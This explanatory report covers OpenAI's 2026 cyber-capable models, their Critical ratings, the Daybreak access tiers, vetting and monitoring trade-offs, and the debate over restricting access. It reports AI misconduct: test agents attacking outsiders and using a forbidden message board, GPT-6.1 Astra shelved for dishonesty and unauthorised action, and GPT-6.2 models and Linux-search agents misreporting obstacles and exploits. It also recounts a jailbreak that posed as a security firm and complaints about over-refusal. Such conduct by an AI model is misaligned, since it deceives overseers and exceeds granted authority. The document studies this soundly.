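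Another OpenAI test also suggests that Astra's restraint was incomplete. When agents came across a message board they were not supposed to use, Astra tried to contact other agents in 27% of cases. It never took the unauthorised action being tested for, whereas Sol did in 52% of cases. Astra behaved better than Sol in both of these OpenAI tests but worse in AISI's, which is a good reason not to rely on any one of them.

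AISI's figures do not show how often the released product would attack outsiders. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes harmful actions that the model starts by itself, and this is partly why OpenAI added the monitor for customers' tasks. Because Astra attacked outsiders in more than a quarter of runs under some conditions, safety depends heavily on that monitor.

### Does a Critical rating constrain OpenAI?

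OpenAI says the Critical rating describes what a model can do without its safeguards, while the release decision depends on whether those safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Under this approach, a company can announce that a model's cyber abilities are Critical and start selling it two days later, which invites the objection that the threshold cannot mean much.

OpenAI's framework supports that reply, because it defines Critical by a model's abilities and then requires safeguards, without banning release or setting a minimum delay. OpenAI had also been strengthening its cyber safeguards since February, when it first treated a model as High, so it did not have to build everything in four weeks. Because of the higher rating, OpenAI paused work, delayed the release and sold a version that refused nearly all exploit writing.

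But OpenAI did not define "sufficiently minimize" with a number. It wrote the standard, ran most of the tests and decided that Astra had passed. It published a good deal of evidence, but not the level of risk at which Astra would have failed. An outsider can check that Astra refused 91.5% of the jailbreak prompts but can't tell whether 80% would have been enough.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework required the company to halt development until it had worked out its Critical safeguards, and on 18 August OpenAI was still rewriting that framework. If the requirement applied as soon as OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical, pausing only the work that broke the new security rules did not satisfy it. OpenAI could answer that "cannot rule out" is not a Critical rating, and that the safeguards were ready by the time it gave the rating on 1 September. That is a reasonable reading of the text, but it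 lets the company affect when its strictest rule takes effect by choosing when to confirm the rating. OpenAI restarted the large training run four days before it confirmed Astra's rating.

A quick release therefore does not break OpenAI's rules. The stronger objection is to the rules themselves, which let OpenAI decide both when a model counts as Critical and how much protection is enough.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

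In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, over its dishonesty and its readiness to act without permission. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI says its safeguards for a Critical model must cover two dangers, including unauthorised action, so the decision fits the company's claim that ability alone does not determine whether a model is released. However, Altman treated the decision as ordinary business, so it is weak evidence that the Critical threshold itself stopped the launch.

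OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. Both were available the same day to customers on several paid ChatGPT plans and to outside developers, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). Unlike GPT-6 Astra in September, neither model began with a limited release.

OpenAI rated both new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Critical. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra achieved full code execution in 53.5% of attempts on recent flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, compared with 50.5% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Irregular found that GPT-6.2 Astra could exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. But no model got past a fully protected target, and the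 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

The smaller model's rating is arguably the more important change. OpenAI treated GPT-6 Sol as High when it released the model on 22 September, but eight weeks later it rated the successor Critical. The successor cost $2 per million input tokens, a quarter of the price of GPT-6.2 Astra. In less than four months, an ability that OpenAI had first suspected in its largest model had reached one it sells for everyday use. Many more people would now encounter the safeguards for a Critical model, including people with no interest in hacking.

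OpenAI made those safeguards stricter in the GPT-6.2 models, which by default refuse more high-risk cyber requests. The company acknowledges that this blocks some legitimate vulnerability research. The models are also less useful than GPT-6 Astra for the cyber tasks they are allowed to do. The maker of the hospitals' file server could therefore get less help with its security after moving to a newer, more capable model. Access to the stronger cyber functions requires separate verification, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*.

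PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* objects that OpenAI began selling comparable abilities openly two weeks after limiting its most capable cyber model to vetted security teams. It argues that banks must now assume attackers have the same tools as their defenders. OpenAI's announcement of the restricted model, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, is dated 5 November, so the gap was 12 days.

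PYMNTS overstates what an ordinary customer gets, because the public models refuse much of what vetted teams can do. But PYMNTS is right that customers can now reach models with similar underlying ability, and that only the safeguards stop an attacker from using it. In early tests, both GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI adjusted their refusals.

The GPT-6.2 release is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", and Infobae reports that the company is investigating the cause. The fault may be much milder than the dishonesty OpenAI saw in GPT-6.1 Astra. But the company does not appear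 to have published comparable scores for that model, so customers can't tell whether OpenAI fixed the problem in GPT-6.2 or decided to tolerate more of it.

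## OpenAI's access tiers, from Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

Security engineers who need more help than OpenAI's public models provide can apply for looser safeguards. OpenAI introduced this scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. It later became the approval system for Daybreak, a wider programme of models, tools and partnerships that OpenAI launched in May. Since August, Daybreak has had two tiers, Blue and Red.

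### From a pilot to two tiers

OpenAI announced the Trusted Access for Cyber pilot on 5 February. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), it acknowledged that restrictions meant to stop attackers had also hindered honest users, because a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from either. OpenAI expected other developers to offer similar abilities soon, some of them in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and it wanted defenders to have OpenAI's models first. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer interruptions, and teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group. The company also set aside $10 million in usage credits for defensive work.

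On 14 April, a week after Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, OpenAI announced that it was expanding its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI wanted to approve people by clear, objective criteria such as proof of identity, and to automate more of the process over time.

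The difference from Anthropic was smaller than it looks from those numbers, because most of the people OpenAI approved got its existing models with fewer interruptions. The new model it introduced that day, GPT-5.4-Cyber, at first went only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It was OpenAI's first cyber-permissive model, trained to refuse fewer security requests, and it could analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI gave it to AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to test the model's abilities and safeguards.

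GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI had trained the preview mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every test. The full version, released on 22 June, was also better at security work. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that it scored 69.8% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of long searches for flaws, compared with 63.1% for GPT-5.5. From then on, a criminal who got into the top tier would gain a model that was more capable as well as less likely to refuse.

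OpenAI divided the programme into Blue and Red on 10 August and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for Red. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Red customers, according to Johnson's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating* reports that OpenAI opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Red customer that day and planned to do the same with GPT-6 Cyber "over the coming weeks". In its own launch message, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), OpenAI promised only to expand access "over time". GPT-5.6-Cyber took almost three months to reach all Red customers, so approval for Red does not guarantee access to the newest model.

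### What an applicant has to do

An individual starts by proving who they are. Max Justicz, a robotics executive who looks for security flaws as a hobby, joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driver's licence, according to Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*

An organisation may have to explain more. According to OpenAI's help page in June, a reviewer might ask about the organisation and its security capabilities, the work it wants to do, the account it will use, and other evidence that it can be trusted. OpenAI also considers how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, which is a much less objective criterion than an identity document. A reviewer could easily conclude that a large security vendor would contribute more than the small company that makes the hospitals' file server, even if both were honest and competent.

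Applicants must also state what they will use the models for and accept legal responsibility for keeping to those uses. They may test only systems they own, operate or have the owner's explicit permission to test. An established company that broke these terms could lose its access and be sued, but those risks are unlikely to deter a criminal who applied with someone else's licence.

OpenAI then tries to ensure that only the approved person uses the account. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) required individuals with access to the most permissive models to turn on login methods that resist phishing (tricking someone into giving up a password) by 1 June. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login system had this protection. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required hardware security keys for every individual Daybreak account. These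 small physical devices respond only to the genuine website, so a user fooled by a fake login page still doesn't give the attacker a working login.

OpenAI continues to monitor how customers use the models after approving their access. It also encourages Codex users to turn on automatic review, in which a separate check examines actions that need special permission before the agent takes them. This could help with the danger revealed by the 2026 testing incidents, where an agent working for an honest customer exceeds its authority. But in August OpenAI "strongly" encouraged the setting without requiring it, so customers could still run agents with full access. Johnson reports that OpenAI added stricter identity and account checks for GPT-6 Cyber, and that the model has to check in with OpenAI more often when a user makes a high-risk request.

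The June help page prohibits approved customers from reselling their access or building it into products for outside users, and a large contract does not guarantee a cyber-permissive model. That month OpenAI made an exception for selected security companies. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that these partners can use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access in what they sell. Until then, approved organisations had mostly used the models on their own systems or ones they had permission to test.

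The file server's maker might therefore get help through a partner security company without applying to OpenAI. The partner keeps direct control of the model, which limits what a dishonest customer could do with it. But OpenAI depends on the partner to check whether the customer owns the server it wants tested.

### What Blue and Red each remove

Blue removes the system-level filters for general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves the models' trained refusals in place. Red gives users a different model, trained to refuse much less.

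OpenAI published an example in May, when the levels had other names. It asked GPT-5.5, with and without Trusted Access, to write an exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, so a defender could check that a patch worked. Without Trusted Access, the model refused or the filter stopped the conversation. With Trusted Access, it built a small vulnerable server and wrote an exploit for it.

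OpenAI then asked the models to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access refused and offered ways to check for the flaw without exploiting it. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote code to attack the live target and confirmed that the code worked on a local test server. The address was a placeholder, so the example doesn't show whether the model would check that the user had permission to attack a real site.

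In August, OpenAI measured the same difference with requests for advanced work, such as combining several flaws into one attack, getting round a login check or gaining higher privileges on a machine. The test records how often a model goes along with the request:

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with normal safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
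| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters raised the rate by only half a percentage point, while switching to GPT-5.6-Cyber raised it by another 93 points. Nearly all the resistance to these requests therefore came from the model's training, and an attacker who bypassed only OpenAI's filters would have gained very little.

OpenAI chose requests that suit Red, but Blue makes a large difference to simpler ones. For example, GPT-6 Astra usually wrote proof-of-concept exploits with Blue and hardly ever did without it. An engineer who needs one exploit to test a patch may get everything they need from Blue, while a professional attack team would soon run into refusals.

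This test counts a request as completed if the model responds, so an exploit that crashes on its first run could still get credit. The 95.0% figure therefore measures the model's willingness to respond and is weak evidence of how much damage it could do. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1% on ExploitGym, which requires working exploits. The two tests use different tasks, so that score doesn't mean a third of its answers to the advanced requests would work.

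In one of OpenAI's examples, that willingness extends to a request for a tool that gets past the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. Cookies can keep a person logged in, so anyone who steals them may be able to enter that person's accounts. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with the request, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and Sol with Blue refused. A company might legitimately want to know whether an intruder could do this to its staff, but criminals want the same tool. In May, OpenAI had listed credential theft among the things its safeguards would still block for approved users. The company may distinguish between building such a tool for an authorised test and using it on a victim, but once the code exists, only the user's honesty prevents its misuse.

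### How vetting trades attackers against defenders

Because a Red model refuses so little, safety depends much more on who gets access. Even accurate vetting can make many mistakes. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10,000 people apply and 1% of them, or 100, are malicious. If the vetting catches 95% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 10% of the 9,900 honest ones, it admits 5 attackers and turns away 990 defenders.

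Because few applicants are attackers, about 91% of the 1,085 people refused are honest, even though the vetting rejects attackers at a much higher rate than defenders. For the same reason, only about one approved user in 1,800 is malicious, so OpenAI would have to watch many honest users to find the five malicious ones.

OpenAI could ask for more or less proof. The middle column below repeats the example, and the others show what a looser or stricter process might do. The last row assumes that criminals take over one in every 200 honest users' accounts during a year.

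| | Looser | Original | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious applicants caught | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| Honest applicants refused | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Attackers admitted | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| Defenders turned away | 198 | 990 | 2,970 |
| Honest users' accounts stolen | 49 | 45 | 35 |

Moving from the looser process to the original keeps out 15 more attackers and turns away 792 more defenders, or about 53 for each attacker. The next step keeps out only four more attackers and turns away another 1,980 defenders, or 495 for each attacker. Whether that step is worthwhile depends on what an attacker could do with the model and what the refused defenders would have done with it. It might be worthwhile for a model that can break into power companies, but it almost certainly isn't for one that mostly reviews code.

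A good argument for having more than one tier is that a single level of vetting would be too strict for routine work or too loose for the strongest models. OpenAI can accept a driver's licence for Blue, where an attacker gains less, and demand much stronger evidence for Red.

When stolen accounts are counted, 50 criminals get in in the original case, 45 with stolen accounts and 5 by deceiving the reviewers. Stricter vetting reduces the total to 36, mostly because fewer approved users have accounts to steal. If OpenAI instead kept the original vetting and hardware keys prevented nine thefts in ten, the total would fall to about 9, and no additional defenders would be refused. Under these assumptions, account security keeps out far more criminals than stricter vetting. But a key can't help if malware takes over a computer after its owner has logged in, or if an approved company has a dishonest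 employee.

The example also assumes that people apply once. If rejected attackers can return with new identities, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, about 14 of the 100 attackers would get in within three attempts, instead of 5. Reviewers need to recognise returning applicants, which is easier with company records than with photos of documents.

### Monitoring customers without reading their data

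OpenAI relies on monitoring to find attackers it has approved by mistake. This is difficult with business customers who have Zero Data Retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. Banks and hospitals may need this to protect confidential records, and security teams may want it because their conversations can contain details of unpatched flaws.

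Customers who want Zero Data Retention have to arrange it separately from Trusted Access. In April, OpenAI warned that it might limit permissive models for customers with Zero Data Retention. It had similar concerns about people who used its models through another company's platform, where OpenAI may not know who the user is or what system they are working on.

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a possible way to monitor such customers. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing safety systems for these customers examine each exchange separately. Someone might ask on Monday how the hospitals' file server handles incoming files, on Tuesday for a file with the wrong length, and on Wednesday for code to run once the memory is overwritten. Each request could pass as ordinary engineering, but together they look like exploit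 development.

Private Safety Processing is meant to connect them in these steps:

1. The customer's conversations stay on computers that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them on its own computers, encrypted with a key that only the customer has.
2. Automated systems look for signs of misuse across related conversations.
3. If they find any, OpenAI learns the type of activity and how serious it appears to be. Its staff do not see the conversations.
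4. The customer gets the full alert and can investigate it.
5. If OpenAI restricts the account, the customer can appeal and choose to share the relevant conversations.

OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned to begin rolling it out in September, along with a technical paper. It presented the system as a safeguard for its frontier models in general. It did not say whether Daybreak customers would be able to combine Zero Data Retention with the most permissive models.

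The system seems better suited to ordinary customers than to Red users. An alert about exploit development would be suspicious at a hospital's billing department, but a firm that tests networks would trigger one every day. To tell an authorised test from a crime, OpenAI would need to know whose server the exploit targeted, which the type and seriousness of the activity don't reveal. A malicious customer might also try to delete or alter conversations stored on its own computers. OpenAI did not explain in August how it would prevent this.

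Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's plan with Anthropic's policy of keeping business customers' data for 30 days if they use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Stored conversations give investigators much better evidence of what a user intended, but they also contain sensitive material that a thief could steal, including details of unpatched flaws. Deciding whether to keep data is harder for cyber work than for most other uses because the risk of misuse and the value of the data are both unusually high.

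### Complaints that Blue is too restricted

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates from several developers' frontier models. OpenAI acknowledged that researchers had run into persistent refusals even with GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it had built to refuse less, and presented GPT-5.6-Cyber as the solution. Jared Atkinson of SpecterOps, an OpenAI partner, said the new model had finished in under a day work that earlier models had not managed in weeks of intermittent effort. He also said fewer unnecessary refusals let authorised researchers keep their momentum.

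That helps people with Red access. Justicz, who used Blue, told Fernholz in November that OpenAI appeared to have recently "nerfed" (weakened) its ability to find vulnerabilities. This is one user's impression, without a comparison of the same task before and after the supposed change. ETV Bharat reports that GPT-6 Astra with Blue refused every task in RemoteExploitBench, a test of attacks on server software, but this doesn't show whether Blue became worse at finding vulnerabilities, because OpenAI intends exploit development of that kind for Red. OpenAI lists the search for vulnerabilities among Blue's main uses, so if Blue had become worse at it, OpenAI would be restricting work that it had told defenders to use Blue for.

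Justicz's experience also gives OpenAI a reason for caution. He had used GPT-5.6 Sol through Blue to examine code in which he had found a flaw years earlier. He told the model about that flaw and asked for others at least as serious. Within two hours, it had found one that could have let attackers take control of servers running Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. Justicz reported it to the Debian Project, which maintains the flawed software and issued a patch. No one is known to have exploited the flaw.

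Justicz had verified his identity with little more than a photo of his licence. A criminal with a convincing licence could have given the model the same instruction and kept the result. This makes it hard to satisfy both concerns that his case raises. If OpenAI makes Blue more useful for finding severe flaws, it has a stronger reason to ask applicants for more evidence, and hobbyists like Justicz would probably have the most trouble supplying it.

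Customers whose requests are mistakenly refused should first check that they are using the approved account and model, according to OpenAI's June help page. If a clearly defensive request still fails, they can send the support team the exact message, the time and a short description of the task. These reports give OpenAI examples for correcting its safeguards, but they are less useful to someone handling a network intrusion at night, who needs an answer before the support team is likely to reply. People who regularly need exploits can apply for Red, which requires separate approval, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*.

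### The dispute over personal accounts

In late October, OpenAI began telling members that it would change how it used data from Blue sessions on personal accounts. Johnson reports that, from the end of November, OpenAI would use the data "to improve our models, including to help strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse". The change would apply even to people who had set their accounts not to share data for training.

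Some users were angry because the announcement suggested that OpenAI could train its models on their methods and then sell the result. An independent researcher may earn a living from methods that competitors don't have. Security sessions can also contain unpublished flaws or details of a client's network. Mathematicians had already raised similar worries, disputing whether OpenAI had used their work with its models to solve problems they were studying.

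Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that the company had since made clear to customers that they could still opt out of training. He said OpenAI would use the data to prevent abuse of its models and would not train on defenders' work. Matin said the message was meant to explain that the company may need information about high-risk activity to protect possible targets.

Matin's reply answers the most serious objection, but it differs noticeably from the original wording. "Improve our models" would naturally include training a model to find more flaws, which goes beyond preventing abuse. The safety work is also somewhat ambiguous. OpenAI could use a researcher's session to teach a filter to recognize an attack without making any model better at hacking, but the researcher's unpublished method would still have gone into an OpenAI system. A precise rule about what the company keeps,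 for how long and for which systems would reassure users more than a general promise about purpose.

The dispute also affects OpenAI's ability to attract defenders. Researchers who distrust the company may keep their most sensitive work out of Daybreak or turn to open-weight models on their own computers. OpenAI would then no longer see that work, including any misuse.

### Support for critical infrastructure

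Many of the organisations that most need help have few security staff and little money for a frontier model. On 3 September, OpenAI announced $1 billion in support for organisations such as water suppliers, electricity companies, local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source projects. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes the commitment as funding for subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) describes it more narrowly, as credit for OpenAI's products, and reports that the company wants recipients to use the credit within six months.

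The sum is a hundred times the credits OpenAI offered with the February pilot, though, like Anthropic's credits for Project Glasswing, it presumably costs the company less than its face value. A short deadline encourages organisations to start quickly, which makes sense if attackers will soon have comparable models. The deadline also helps OpenAI commercially, because a utility that builds its security work around Daybreak may keep paying after the credit runs out.

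For a small water company, paying for the model may be easier than acting on what it finds. Justicz spent about $5,000 on subscriptions and usage to find several exploits, so even a small share of $1 billion would pay for a lot of searching. The company still needs someone who can tell whether a finding is real and install a fix without interrupting the water supply. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI had offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits along with technical help, and their teams had confirmed and installed fixes while the systems kept running.

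The new programme therefore includes training. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which gives security support to thousands of American public bodies. An initial group of public-sector and water-system defenders gets Daybreak with guided training and hands-on help, and OpenAI plans to add more defenders once it has a repeatable method. The company has not said how large the first group is. It has also held meetings for utilities, and the second drew participants from 40 states and the District of Columbia. Attendance shows that utilities are interested, but not how many use the models.

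OpenAI has since added tools that do more of the repair work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes two products from November. Daybreak Red Team, which is separate from the Red tier, uses several agents to look for flaws in a web application and later checks whether a patch blocks the attack. Defense Factory traces a reported flaw through the code and proposes a fix. Engineers still have to review and test each fix, so an organisation with no engineers would need a supplier or partner to do this.

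Industrial equipment requires additional care because a mistake can have physical effects. OpenAI works with Dragos, which specialises in securing such equipment. ETV Bharat reports that in a mock power plant built by Dragos, GPT-6 Cyber found two previously unknown flaws in software for managing protective relays, the devices that cut off part of an electrical network during a fault. An attacker could use the flaws to learn the relays' settings and the conditions under which they disconnect the power. OpenAI adjusted the model's safeguards after the tests. It had said in June that it wanted to give those safeguards more information about which systems an approved customer operates. That would also help with the problem of permission, because a filter with a list of a utility's substations could allow tests on those and stop an agent from attacking a neighbour's.

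The programme also includes governments outside the United States, and by June OpenAI had agreements with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and European Union institutions. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month and that Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. The $1 billion offer started in the United States, and in September OpenAI said it would extend the offer to partner countries within weeks. A water company in a country without such a partnership can still apply to Daybreak, but may have to pay for its own use of the model.

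## Does restricting access help defenders?

The case for keeping the strongest hacking models from the public rests on three premises:

1. Attackers could do more harm with such a model than they can already.
2. Restriction delays the day when they get one.
3. Defenders use the delay to fix flaws that attackers would otherwise have exploited.

All three premises have to hold. A long delay doesn't protect the hospitals if the maker of their file server never gets to use the model, or if the hospitals don't install the maker's patch. The premises also don't account for the honest defenders whom vetting turns away along with attackers.

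OpenAI and Anthropic have disagreed mainly about how many defenders should get access, and less about whether to restrict it. In April 2026, when Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, OpenAI offered models with fewer guardrails to vetted bodies at every level of government. *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* (Gold, 2026) quotes Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, as saying that the company should not reserve its help for "the Fortune 50". OpenAI called its approach "controlled acceleration". It rejected both unrestricted release and access for a few selected organisations, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*. Anthropic argued that a more gradual release was needed to slow an arms race with hackers. The two companies' approaches have since become more similar.

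### What attackers have done with AI

The best-known attack used a closed model that anyone could pay for. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that spies had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in a campaign it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic, the attackers targeted about 30 organisations, broke into a few and used the model for 80–90% of the work. They got the model to comply partly by pretending to work for a security firm running defensive tests. Anthropic interrupted the operation, as Parameter's *OpenAI warns new AI models could enable zero day exploits* notes, but some of the break-ins had already succeeded.

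Many attackers don't need the most capable models. In Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026), Baker lists phishing, reconnaissance, malware development and avoiding detection as things criminals already do with AI, and adds that mid-tier models are good enough to give them an advantage. The Vanguard USA has also covered mass AI-assisted attempts to exploit old flaws in PHP, a language for building websites. Withholding the best model does little to prevent any of this. Restriction mainly targets the narrower danger that someone without expert skills could find unknown flaws and build exploits for them.

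The broader figures are worrying but hard to interpret. Google's threat intelligence group counted 5,045 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* reports that the group also warned of a similar rise in the number of flaws under attack. Attackers may be exploiting more flaws because AI has made them better at it, or because defenders are publishing more flaws to choose from. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, concluded in November that AI was industrialising attacks and shortening the time before flaws are exploited, according to Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026).

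The public record probably gives a distorted picture of which models attackers use. Anthropic could describe the spying campaign because the attackers used Anthropic's service. When a gang runs an open-weight model on its own computers, no developer sees the conversations, and the victim usually can't tell whether a model helped. The known cases therefore can't establish whether the attackers who use closed models prefer them to open-weight ones.

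There is fairly good evidence that AI makes attacks faster and more numerous, but much less evidence from real attacks that criminals can yet do what GPT-6.2 Astra did on the simulated network Zero Energy. This is consistent with restrictions working, but also with attackers being slow to adopt new tools.

### How long the delay lasts

If a developer restricts its best model and protects it from theft, attackers have to wait for an open-weight model that is as good. AISI estimated in July 2026 that two Chinese open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The NCSC put the gap at four to six months. OpenAI described open-weight cyber models as only a few months behind the frontier, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026).

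OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so with a lag of four to seven months, a comparable open-weight model would appear between January and April 2027. A match for GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, would appear between March and June. This fits the forecast by the NCSC's Peter Haigh that open-weight models will match Astra's cyber ability during 2027. These estimates are rough because a model can catch up on ordinary tasks and still fail the hardest ones. An attacker who needs one difficult exploit might have to wait longer than the average lag.

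An open-weight model can also be more useful to an attacker than a closed one with the same test score. The attacker can retrain it to stop refusing and to get better at hacking, without anyone monitoring its use. But the attacker has to pay for the computers to run it.

Restricting access does even less to protect against flaws that are already public. OpenAI expects that within a few years, frontier models will probably be able to find any vulnerability in a software project. It adds that "even less capable models may be able to develop exploits once disclosed", as quoted in Cybernews' *OpenAI's agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars*. Once the file server's maker publishes its patch, an ordinary model might be able to turn it into an exploit. From then on, the hospitals' safety depends on how quickly they update, regardless of who has access to the strongest model.

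Defenders can also lose part of their head start while they wait for approval. ENISA got access in July 2026 after months of discussions with OpenAI, according to Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités*. If attackers are five months behind and an agency spends three of those months applying, it has two months left to find and fix vulnerabilities.

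### What defenders found in Linux and Firefox

OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel in mid-October 2026 shows in unusual detail how much defenders can find with a head start. The company used GPT-6 Cyber, which it had not yet released. Linux runs Android phones, cloud services and supercomputers.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes how the search worked. One group of AI agents picked out the security-relevant parts of the kernel that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of the code. A second group read those parts and listed possible flaws within 12 hours. Other agents tried to trigger each flaw on an isolated virtual machine, and exploit-writing agents attacked the most promising ones with a normal Linux system's standard protections switched on. The system also wrote a patch for each exploited flaw. People reviewed every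 exploit, patch and severity rating before OpenAI sent it to the kernel's maintainers.

| Result of the Linux search | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 2,308 |
| Flaws that the agents could reproduce | 1,724 |
| Distinct flaws that gave an ordinary user full control | 948 |
| Exploited flaws that were previously unknown | 588 |
| Critical findings sent to maintainers with proposed patches | 304 |

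Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) explains that all 948 exploits let someone who already has a limited account on a machine take complete control of it, but don't by themselves let anyone in from the internet. An intruder who exploited the hospitals' file server might at first have only the limited permissions of the file-transfer program. One of these exploits would then give the intruder control of the whole machine. OpenAI therefore advises assuming that an attacker with resources and a limited account on an out-of-date system has full control of it.

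The agents' own reports needed checking. In an early run, they claimed 200 successful exploits, but reviewers found that 20 of these used an unknown flaw other than the one the agent was supposed to use. Those attacks still worked, but a maintainer who relied on the report would have patched the wrong code. OpenAI tightened the instructions and added an independent check.

The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,279 for each of the 948 flaws. In July, OpenAI had run the same system with GPT-5.6 Sol and got 166 exploits for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. The cost per exploit fell by nearly 60% in three months, while maintainers kept fixing flaws. OpenAI also compared its costs with the $20,000 and $70,000 that hacking contests had paid for such an exploit, and valued its results at up to $66 million. That valuation is too generous, because no contest would pay the usual price 948 times. But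 the low cost matters for attackers. In a smaller campaign against a version of Linux with fewer openings, the system produced 21 exploits for $32,936, so an attacker with an equally good model could get a few for far less than a million dollars.

GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated high severity. It also found that 30 known issues were more serious than reported, according to ETV Bharat. Mozilla had already used several generations of AI models, including Mythos Preview, to secure the browser.

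A search with one model evidently misses flaws that the next model will find. But whether restriction helps depends on how well defenders have searched by the time attackers catch up. If criminals get an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Cyber in spring 2027, they will be searching code that defenders have already searched with an equally good model. The head start can therefore be valuable even if each new model finds more flaws, provided defenders have fixed what they found.

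### How many of the flaws have patches

Press accounts of the patches conflict. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that the software's owners had patched all the flaws in Firefox and Linux. TechRadar's headline, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, makes a similar claim, but the article gives a much lower number.

The claim is close to true for Firefox. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, confirmed that the model had "helped us ship fixes to millions of users", but gave no count. Help Net Security reported that Mozilla had released fixes for many of the flaws, and ITPro reported a little later that Mozilla had patched all of them.

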